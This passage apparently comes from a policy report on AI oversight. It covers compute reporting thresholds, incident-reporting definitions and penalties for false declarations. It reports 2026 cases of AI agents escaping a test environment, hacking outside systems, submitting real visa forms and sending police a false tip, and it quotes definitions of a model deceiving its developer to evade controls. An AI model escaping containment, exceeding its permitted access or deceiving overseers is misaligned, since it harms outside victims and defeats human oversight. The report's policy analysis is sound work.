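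Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure these savings. Some of the experiments used models far smaller than today's, so a tenfold adjustment could be badly wrong for frontier models. The adjustments would also make authorities more dependent on self-reports. To apply the right threshold, an official would need to know whether a model was trained using a teacher model or expanded from a smaller one, and the developer would usually be the only source of that information.

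### Gaming and honest efficiency

A developer may use one of these techniques for reasons other than avoiding the law. Distillation makes models cheaper to run, and expansion saves money and electricity. The compute figure would be the same whether a company finished below a threshold because its lawyers asked for that result or because its engineers found a better method.

The difference matters much less for monitoring than for punishment. Nobody should fine a company for being efficient, but governments lack a report on a capable model either way. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered both cases by including models likely to perform as well as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2024, however little compute they used. But knowing whether the law applied would have required testing a model or predicting its performance,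 and legislators dropped the clause before the final version.

Authorities could look for gaming by comparing the training compute of many models. If an unusual number finished just below $10^{25}$ FLOP, that would suggest developers were trying to stay under the threshold. Developers below it don't file a notice, but the AI Office could find most of the compute figures in the technical documentation it can request.

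### The dispute over thresholds

The policy writer Dean Ball argued against compute thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Ball accepts that some US banking rules also create bad incentives by becoming stricter as a bank grows, but companies generally still want to grow. Companies already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to do so.

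Ball also argues that efficiency gains will make any fixed threshold outdated. One of his examples is a model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later, with roughly one eighteenth as many parameters. If governments keep raising the threshold, smaller companies will soon reach the same capabilities below it. If they leave it alone, it will cover more and more of the industry as compute gets cheaper.

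Forecasts support the second half of that argument. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. It projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 estimates ranged from about 10 in a conservative scenario to 80 in an aggressive one. The projection did not count post-trained versions of the same model separately.

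Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above the EU's lower threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP at the end of 2024. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ so that officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens more models were likely to cross the current threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite calls from experts and EU governments.

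Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, also from 2024, defends thresholds as a first filter. Governments would require tests for dangerous capabilities only above a certain level of compute, and would restrict a model only if the tests found them. Without this filter, every developer would have to run the tests, including start-ups that could not afford them. The article accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but considers the alternatives worse. For instance, the number of users is a weaker indicator of what a model can do, and nobody knows it until after release.

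Transformer is less convincing when it calls it very unlikely that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then brazenly lie to the government about it. Volkswagen had far more at stake when it cheated on emissions tests. Ball's later Hyperdimensional essay, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, adds that developers might obscure a run's size by splitting it between data centres, though he did not expect leading American companies to do so.

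Ball also doubted that a threshold covering only the largest companies would add much because, in Ball's view, those companies already took safety seriously. That view is harder to defend after 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into other organizations' systems and an Anthropic model sent police a false tip.

The two sides disagree more about regulation than about reporting. Ball writes that governments could still require reports at "frontier compute" levels, and he calls thresholds reasonable as a temporary way to get a few large companies to talk to the government. He mainly objects to using them to impose costly duties. A monitoring system needs only the reports, so lawmakers could set one threshold for a short declaration and a higher one for safety duties. Developers would have little reason to avoid the lower threshold if crossing it only meant filling in a form. The EU currently uses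 $10^{25}$ FLOP for both, which gives developers near that level more reason to stay below it.

### Thresholds for companies

Ball's comparison with banks suggests another way to decide who must report, based on a feature of the company such as its revenue. Companies seldom give up revenue to avoid paperwork, and outside auditors often check revenue figures for other reasons. A company that qualified could have to report all its significant training, including distilled models and models it never released. Officials could then ask for a report without first deciding where one model ends and the next begins.

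A revenue test alone would select the wrong companies. A supermarket chain has plenty of revenue and may train no models, while a new laboratory could raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before selling anything. California therefore combines revenue with a compute test. Compute determines which developers must report incidents, and revenue determines which of those developers must also report on internal use.

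A threshold based on total spending on AI development would cover a laboratory with no sales. Erben and colleagues identify two problems with a related idea, a threshold based on the cost of training a single model. There is no agreement on whether to include salaries and failed experiments, and computing gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 each year, so after five years the same budget would buy roughly 4.5 times as much compute. The final version of SB 1047 deliberately used this effect. It covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, so the compute needed to qualify would have risen as prices fell.

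A threshold based on a company's total spending on compute would avoid some of these problems. It would exclude salaries and automatically include failed experiments, and much of the spending would appear in invoices from chip sellers and cloud providers. Erben and colleagues estimate that $10^{25}$ FLOP costs about $7 million. At that price, a company that spent $500 million a year on compute could perform about $7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, enough for several runs above California's threshold. The company might use most of that compute to serve customers, but its spending would give an authority a reason to ask how the compute was used.

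Companies could still avoid a spending threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries or partners, so the law would have to count affiliated companies together. Spending and compute thresholds would both miss a small team that found a very cheap way to train a dangerous model. Lawmakers could use spending to decide which companies report regularly, and keep a compute threshold for individual runs by everyone else. A company above the spending threshold then couldn't avoid reporting a run by keeping it just below $10^{25}$ FLOP.

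## Which incidents count as reportable

A developer has to judge for itself whether an event fits a legal description of an incident, whereas it can compare its training compute with a threshold. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into or misused outside systems several times. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether any law required the developers to report even the worst of these cases.

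*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition covers both events that caused real-world harm and near misses.

### Three definitions

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
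- There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. On the most natural reading, a developer would not have to report an agent that escaped and stole $900 million without hurting or deceiving anyone at the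 company.

California's whistleblower law defines "critical safety incident" a little more broadly than the state's reporting law does. Under *Labor Code section 1107*, the theft of a model's weights counts even if it leads only to property damage, and the model need not be a frontier model. An employee could therefore witness a "critical safety incident" that the company had no duty to report.

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The threshold for property damage is much lower than California's, because one badly damaged business could be enough. The threshold for deaths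 is also lower, because the developer need not have lost control of the model or its weights. The definition still requires harm. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, though Fischer and Presta note that this guidance is not binding.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, on 16 October 2026. Under this guidance, a control incident occurs when an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. An incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.

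"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent obeys instructions that a criminal hid on a web page, the agencies do not treat the result as a control incident, even if the damage is the same as if the agent had acted unprompted.

A control near-miss is an event that posed "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming a control incident but did not become one. If an agent found the password to a live system and a monitor stopped it before it logged in, that would probably qualify.

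### Six cases from 2026

| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Developer told | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July | July | EU's AI Office | OpenAI disclosed it |
| OpenAI agents at RubyGems | May | Unclear | No formal report to the AI Office by mid-September | Independent researchers, 11 September |
| OpenAI agent at Australia's Medicare statistics portal | By late August | By late August | Australian government, a month after noticing | In the press by 23 September |
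| Google's Gemini at three companies | During an outside laboratory's tests | Unclear | The public, after nearly two months | *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment |
| Anthropic model on a State Department site | May and August | By early October | US government, by October | Anthropic disclosed it in October |
| Anthropic model on a Philadelphia police site | July | Late September | Police, early October | Anthropic disclosed it in October |

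The Hugging Face incident was the most serious. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report. It also let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigate, although it had no legal duty to do so. METR published its investigation on 26 August. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the think tank GovAI in September 2026, says that such voluntary investigations identified concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

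RubyGems is an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers said OpenAI agents had targeted it in May, partly by looking for a way to exploit a recently discovered flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. Outsiders can see the traffic that reached RubyGems, but OpenAI has the records of what its agents were told to do.

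OpenAI later apologised for its handling of the Medicare breach. It admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings with the Australian government instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation.

Anthropic's cases involved no hacking. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Hoefer writes that the department processed none of them. In the other, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

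### What the developers had to report

The next table applies each definition to these facts. The US agencies published their guidance after all six events, and it is not binding, so the last column shows only what would have been reportable if the guidance had been law at the time.

| Incident | California: critical safety incident | EU: serious incident | US guidance: control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
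| Hugging Face | No, according to state officials | Disputed | Yes |
| RubyGems | Not clearly | Arguable | Only if the researchers are right |
| Medicare portal | Not clearly | Arguable | Probably |
| Gemini | Not clearly | Arguable | Probably |
| State Department | No | Very doubtful | Yes |
| Philadelphia police | No | Very doubtful | Yes, if one false tip is "significant" |

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Californian officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. The text of the law largely explains why. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both kinds of conduct that the law associates with catastrophic risk, but nobody was hurt and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion.

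The clause on deception comes closest to covering the case because it does not require harm. But to apply it, an official would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, not just got past its barriers, and that this revealed a higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would make both judgements before the state learned of the incident.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. New York's and Illinois' laws will not help much, because they set shorter deadlines but use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident, which covers few incidents.

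Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to file the report it sent to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta say the attack arguably falls outside the definition because it caused none of the listed harms.

The status of incidents during testing is also disputed. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue the Act does not cover escapes from test environments, because it exempts pre-market research. If they are right, a developer might have to report a break-in by a released model but not an identical one by an unreleased model, which could well be more capable. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the AI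 Office's current investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic as a test of this question.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. Euractiv's headline presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but the article acknowledges that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had used as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly.

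Other laws do not fill the gap. Fischer and Presta point out that most of the reported attacks did not expose personal data, so data breach laws would rarely apply. The main US anti-hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, which is hard to establish when an agent acts without instructions.

Even if every developer had been honest and reported everything the law clearly required, the authorities might not have received a single report about these six cases. Some developers still behaved poorly. OpenAI, for example, could have told the Australian government sooner. But a fine for concealment would not have changed much, because most of the silence was either lawful or defensible. The law does not yet require developers to report the right facts about incidents.

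Differing definitions would also distort internationally pooled data. If California, the EU and a country that had adopted the US agencies' definition each forwarded the incidents their rules covered, the same six events could be counted as zero incidents, one incident or six. Even "near miss" has no fixed meaning. The visa applications caused no harm, so *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* would treat them as a near miss at most, while the agencies' guidance would treat them as an actual control incident. States would have to agree on categories before they could compare numbers.

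Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If none of the 2026 cases qualified as critical safety incidents, readers of the first report could conclude that little had gone wrong that year. The law also requires another department to review some of its definitions annually, including "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but not "critical safety incident".

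### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI reviews the American state laws and the EU regime and proposes seven changes.

1. **Make near misses reportable.** Developers would have to report some events in which a safeguard worked only at the last moment.
2. **Cover training, evaluation and internal use.** At least three of the six cases above happened during tests, so this change would matter as much as a lower harm threshold. In the EU it would also settle the argument about the research exemption.
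3. **Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.** OpenAI chose to let METR investigate. Under this proposal it would have had no choice.
4. **Require more reliable attribution of agents.** Victims and investigators need to be able to tell whose agent was responsible. It took about four months for the RubyGems activity to become public.
5. **Specify what data developers must preserve.** An investigator cannot resolve a dispute like the one over RubyGems if the developer has deleted the agents' logs.
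6. **Pilot safe harbours** to encourage candid, early reports.
7. **Make developers plan repairs.** Authorities would check that the developer had made the changes, and ensure that other developers learned from the failure.

Only the first two recommendations concern what counts as reportable. The third, fourth and fifth would make reports easier to check. This matters for a monitoring system because whether an action was "uninstructed" depends on the instructions, which the developer or tester holds. A law could adopt the agencies' definition word for word and still leave the company to decide, from its own records, whether an incident had occurred. Preserved logs would at least allow someone else to review that decision later.

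GovAI's proposals leave open who should report when an outside laboratory is running the model. In the Gemini case, the laboratory was presumably well placed to see the attacks first, while Google knew the model better. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 400 participants from government, industry and elsewhere, and lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. A simple solution would be to require both the laboratory and the developer to report. The authority would receive some duplicates, but it could compare the two accounts.

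### Objections to a wider duty

The most practical objection is that an authority could receive far more reports than it can read, because agents quite often attempt things they should not do. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

As an invented example, suppose that five developers each report 200 near misses a month and that an official needs two hours to assess each one. That comes to 2,000 hours of work. A unit of 36 people working 150 hours a month has 5,400 hours, so the reports would take up 37% of its time. If developers instead sent a short entry for each event, and officials spent six minutes on most of them and two hours on the worst 5%, the total would be

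$$950 \times 0.1 + 50 \times 2 = 195 \text{ hours},$$

or less than 4% of the unit's time. GovAI's brief makes a similar distinction by reserving independent investigations for sufficiently serious events.

Sorting reports by severity has a weakness because the developer would do the sorting. In their guidance, the agencies tell companies to set their own severity scores and leave a common scale for later. Until there is one, a company could label an embarrassing escape as minor and expect nobody to look at it closely. Officials could discourage this by examining a random sample of the minor entries in full.

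Vagueness is a harder problem. The agencies wrote their definition for engineers who want to improve their safeguards, and words such as "significant", "implicit" and "reasonably foreseeable" work well enough for that purpose. If the same words appeared in a law with fines attached, a cautious company would report almost everything and an aggressive one almost nothing, which would make the aggressive company's safety record look better.

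Drafting a more precise definition can take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, but the rule to implement it was still awaiting White House review in November 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Meanwhile, CISA has been adding detail to its existing reporting form.

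Lawmakers could avoid much of the vagueness by listing specific events instead of defining a general concept. The agencies' guidance already gives examples of control incidents, including unauthorized communication with outsiders, financial transactions and control of physical equipment. A law could require a report whenever an agent, without instructions, did any of these things or gained access to a computer system outside the company. That rule would probably have covered five of the six cases, and RubyGems as well if the researchers are right. The law would also need a general clause to cover unusual events that nobody had thought to list, but companies could no longer use the vagueness of that clause to avoid reporting an ordinary break-in.

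Reporting could also remain voluntary for some incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and discusses the roles of mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Experience in aviation suggests that voluntary reports of near misses might well be more candid than mandatory ones, though they could not replace mandatory reports for counting incidents.

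The third objection is that a candid report could incriminate the company that files it, and events in California have made that danger less hypothetical. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September after the Hugging Face attack and had subpoenaed the company by early October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack, which the state's own officials said the company did not have to report. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices.

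Other developers may conclude that OpenAI would have been better off revealing less. That conclusion would be risky, since Hugging Face could have discovered the attack and gone public itself, but it is more tempting when there is no outside victim, as with most near misses. American companies also have less legal protection than individuals, because US courts have long held that corporations have no constitutional right against self-incrimination.

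Besides creating a safe harbour, lawmakers could reduce the danger by separating the notice from the explanation. The first report would state what the agent did, when, and whom it affected. An analysis of the causes, which is much more useful to a plaintiff, would follow under stronger confidentiality. California's form is already close to such a notice, and the state exempts incident reports from its public records law. Splitting the report would also have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI delayed its notice so that it could finish its investigation.

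None of these changes would help with an incident that the developer does not notice. Anthropic took about two months to discover the false tip in Philadelphia, and a wider definition would not have shortened that time. The agencies advise developers to set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents, and California lets members of the public report directly to the state. But victims can use these channels only if they know an AI agent was involved, which the Philadelphia police learned from Anthropic.

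## Penalties and personal liability for false declarations

A company that is clearly required to report may still lie or file nothing. Its choice depends partly on the penalties that it and the people who approved the report could face.

### What makes a declaration false in law

To penalize a false statement, an authority normally has to show that the falsehood mattered, and that the speaker knew about it or was at least careless.

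Violations of 18 USC 1001, the general US law against lying to the federal government, are harder to prove than violations of the other relevant laws. According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual*, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knowingly and wilfully made a false and material statement about a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction.

A false statement is material if it could influence a decision the agency has to make, even if the agency never believed or read it. Suppose a developer declares $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for a run that took $3 \times 10^{26}$. Both figures are above a threshold of $10^{26}$, so the developer might argue that the lie changed nothing. A prosecutor could reply that officials use the size of a run to decide which models to examine first.

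The department takes "wilfully" to mean that the speaker knew that lying was unlawful, but not necessarily which law it broke, so an honest error is not a crime. Standard methods of estimating training compute give such different results that a developer could plausibly pass off quite a large lie as a choice of method. But several courts have treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so an executive who told engineers not to write the figures down could still be liable.

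A statement that is literally true but misleading is harder to prosecute than a false one, although courts interpret the literal-truth defence narrowly. A developer that submitted forty reassuring test results and left out one alarming result might escape conviction unless it had a legal duty to disclose it.

A false statement can be a crime even if it was voluntary and unsworn, but to convict someone of concealment, prosecutors must prove that the law required disclosure at the time. No federal law requires developers to report their training runs. A company with something to hide is therefore safer not mentioning a run, which would not be a crime, than knowingly giving the Commerce Department a false figure.

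### Fines in the AI laws

Under California's SB 53, a developer may not say anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks its frontier models pose or how it manages them. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so an honest but unreasonable estimate would still break the law. New York and Illinois have similar bans with the same kind of exception.

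| Law | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No intent needed, but reasonable good-faith statements are exempt | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Good-faith exception | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intentional or negligent | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
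| US, 18 USC 1001 | Knowing and wilful | For a company, $500,000 or twice the gain or loss; for a person, five years in prison as well as a fine |

California and New York both lowered their maximum penalties. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 records that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets them at $1 million and $3 million. It also adds a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, for a developer that doesn't file its ownership statement or correct false information in it.

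The state bans have two gaps that matter for monitoring. They cover statements about risk and safety frameworks, so a false date for a training run might not violate them. And in California and New York, the main fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but face no fine under it for the lie.

The EU's rule is broader. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" among the grounds for a fine, which can be imposed for negligence alone. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* gives a separate, lower maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for false answers to national authorities.

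### What the fines are worth to a large developer

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). A $1 million fine is about 0.006% of that, or eight minutes of revenue.

Whether a fine deters also depends on what the company saves by hiding something. With $R$ as the cost of reporting and $F$ as the fine, the deterrence formula gives the lowest chance of being caught and fined at which honesty is cheaper:

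$$p = \frac{R}{F + R}$$

The table uses the invented costs from earlier in the report, $20 million for declaring a routine training run and $150 million for reporting a serious incident.

| Fine | Chance needed, routine run | Chance needed, serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 95% | 99% |
| $3 million | 87% | 98% |
| $168 million (3% of $5.6 billion) | 11% | 47% |
| $2.04 billion (3% of $68 billion) | 1% | 7% |
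| Twice the amount saved | 33% | 33% |

The two EU figures are based on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in 2025 ($1.4 billion) and in 2026, each multiplied by four. They are far apart because the company grew fast. The AI Act uses turnover in the preceding financial year, so a fine imposed in 2026 would probably be closer to the smaller figure.

The last row applies the federal rule, assuming a court would count the avoided cost as a gain. The fine then grows with that cost, so the necessary chance of detection stays at one third. But prosecutors would have to prove the lie beyond reasonable doubt, which makes a one-in-three chance harder to reach.

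These are maximum fines for a single violation. A developer that sent New York four false quarterly summaries could owe $10 million, which would lower the chance of detection needed for deterrence in the routine run to 67%. The formula also assumes that the company eventually pays the cost it tried to avoid. If it had already profited from an early release and kept the $20 million, a $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

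Fines are only part of what a company stands to lose. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reports that Volkswagen has put the total cost of its diesel scandal at more than €30 billion. A developer caught lying could also lose customers and government contracts. The state fines, however, add almost nothing to those losses. They also barely distinguish a lie from a failure to report, since California sets the same maximum for both.

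### Making officers sign

Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine, while the executive who hid the problem may already have collected a bonus. Personal liability is meant to correct this by penalizing the executive directly.

After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. They must also attest that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls and any fraud by employees with a significant role in those controls, according to FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if the certification was wilful. The Justice Department took the view that it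 could also prosecute executives who fail to certify, according to a statement by then-Senator Joe Biden (2003) in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*.

An April 2024 version of SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill, would have required a developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). SB 53 has no such requirement.

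It is unclear whether signatures make companies more honest. In June 2002, US regulators ordered the heads of 688 large firms to certify their earnings by 14 August. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* found that investors reacted neither to the firms that certified nor to those that missed the deadline. Investors may already have known which accounts to trust, or thought that a dishonest executive would sign anyway. The study measured what investors believed, which is only indirect evidence about honesty.

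*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) examined company accounts and found that after 2002, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but did more to reach earnings targets through business decisions, such as cutting research spending. Sarbanes-Oxley changed auditing at the same time, so the improvement in the estimates can't be credited to executives' signatures alone. The shift resembles what happened in Ecuador, where firms corrected their revenue figures and inflated their costs.

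Certification may even protect chief executives from being replaced. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore compared firms that had to meet all of the act's requirements with firms that were temporarily exempt from one of them. Among firms that had to correct their published accounts, the exempt ones became 45% more likely to replace their chief executive than before the act, while the fully regulated ones became 26% less likely. Boards may have taken compliance as a sign that the chief executive had done enough.

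### Naming the responsible manager in advance

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016, requires each senior manager to have a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Senior managers must also disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told.

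The case of Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, is very close to one of false declaration. In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority decided to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior roles in finance because he had approved a letter in which the bank misled the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 and reduced the fine to £1.1 million. Staley had not written the letter, so the case is a useful warning to executives who approve what their lawyers draft.

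Evidence of a wider effect is thin. In a 2020 evaluation by Britain's banking regulator, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but they were reporting on themselves and knew which answer the regulator hoped for.

Prosecutors charged Volkswagen's managers under ordinary criminal law. In the United States, Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office there, received a seven-year prison sentence in 2017 for helping to deceive regulators. In Germany, a court in Braunschweig did not convict four former managers of fraud until May 2025. Connor reports that the former head of diesel engine development received four and a half years in prison and another manager two years and seven months. The most senior of the four, a former member of the brand's development board, received a suspended sentence.

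Another fraud trial, with three defendants, had just begun in November 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *VW-Dieselprozess* (2026). The civil cases are also unfinished. Tageblatt's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026) reports that Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, was to pay €4.1 million of the roughly €300 million in damage attributed to him, but a court ruled in October that the shareholders' approval of the deal was invalid.

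These sentences may have made other carmakers more careful, but EU regulators also began requiring emissions tests on real roads in 2017. Any improvement since then could be due to the tests, which made the same lie much easier to detect.

### Stock-market filings

The self-report that exposes a developer to the most legal risk may be one it writes for investors. A company that sells shares to the US public must first file a registration statement. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought those shares can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that it had to include, and they do not have to prove intent to deceive. Directors and the officers who signed the statement are also liable unless they can show that they investigated properly.

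The damages depend on how much investors lost. Suppose a developer sells $50 billion of shares while hiding the serious incident described above, and the shares fall by 10% when the incident becomes public. Investors lose $5 billion, so the developer could expect to lose less money by disclosing the incident if the chance of being caught and sued successfully were above about 3%. Investors can bring the case themselves, whereas only the attorney general can sue for the fines in California's AI law.

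Filings can contain facts that an AI monitor would want. Fortune reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. No American AI law requires a developer to report anything comparable.

Securities law protects investors, so a fact is material only if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Such an investor may not care about the number of FLOP in a training run or a near miss that caused no losses. Companies can also protect themselves from liability with general warnings that their models might behave unexpectedly. A developer that never sells shares to the public does not have to file a registration statement, though lying to private investors is still fraud.

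### The case against harsh penalties

Executives who fear prison will have lawyers write the reports. A lawyer can replace "the agent copied passwords from a live server" with "the model exhibited unanticipated behaviour", which is true but nearly useless. Asking for specific facts would limit this, because it is difficult to be vague about a start date, a FLOP count, or whether an agent entered another company's system. Judgements about risk leave more room for evasion, and harsh penalties for getting them wrong would encourage companies to offer as few as possible.

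Near misses are the events most likely to go unreported. An engineer who reports one takes on a legal risk they could have avoided by staying silent. If the law doesn't require the report, even a small risk of prosecution for a careless sentence may be enough to deter them.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Carter Ledyard's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) describes how chief executives and finance chiefs try to protect themselves by having lower-level staff sign "subcertifications." Prosecutors say Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, knew about the illegal software by May 2014. He denies responsibility, and his trial had stalled for health reasons when the court sentenced the four managers below him. An AI company could similarly have its compliance officer sign a declaration about training runs that the officer had no power to inspect. A law could avoid this by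 naming the position that must sign, as SB 1047 did, and by requiring that person to have access to the underlying records.

These are good reasons to define the offence narrowly, but they don't justify mild penalties for deliberate lies. A law can be lenient towards a company that reports promptly, gets something wrong and corrects it, and very harsh towards one that knowingly submits a false figure. American aviation already does both, since pilots can escape a penalty for an unintentional violation they report, but not for a crime. California and New York let developers amend incident reports, and their good-faith exceptions protect reasonable mistakes. Lawmakers could go further and guarantee that developers won't be fined for errors they correct before anyone asks about them. With that protection, a fine of twice the gain would mainly threaten companies that meant to deceive.

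An international monitoring body could not itself fine a developer or imprison an executive. It would depend on national prosecutors, who might not want to weaken a leading domestic company. Other states may be unable to bring a foreign executive to trial. US prosecutors charged Winterkorn in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its own citizens to countries outside the EU. A treaty could require its members to make false declarations a crime, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for the activities it bans, but each government would still decide whether to prosecute.

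## Cloud providers' records as a check on developers

A cloud provider must keep records to bill the developers that rent its chips, so a developer that makes a false declaration does not control all the evidence. An authority could compare the declaration with the provider's records, much as tax authorities compare an employee's return with the employer's figures.

### What a provider knows

Cloud providers normally promise not to look at a customer's code or data, and some offer services that make looking technically impossible. They still know a lot about what their machines are doing. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers to work out what information providers record.

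| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably by making the work slower |
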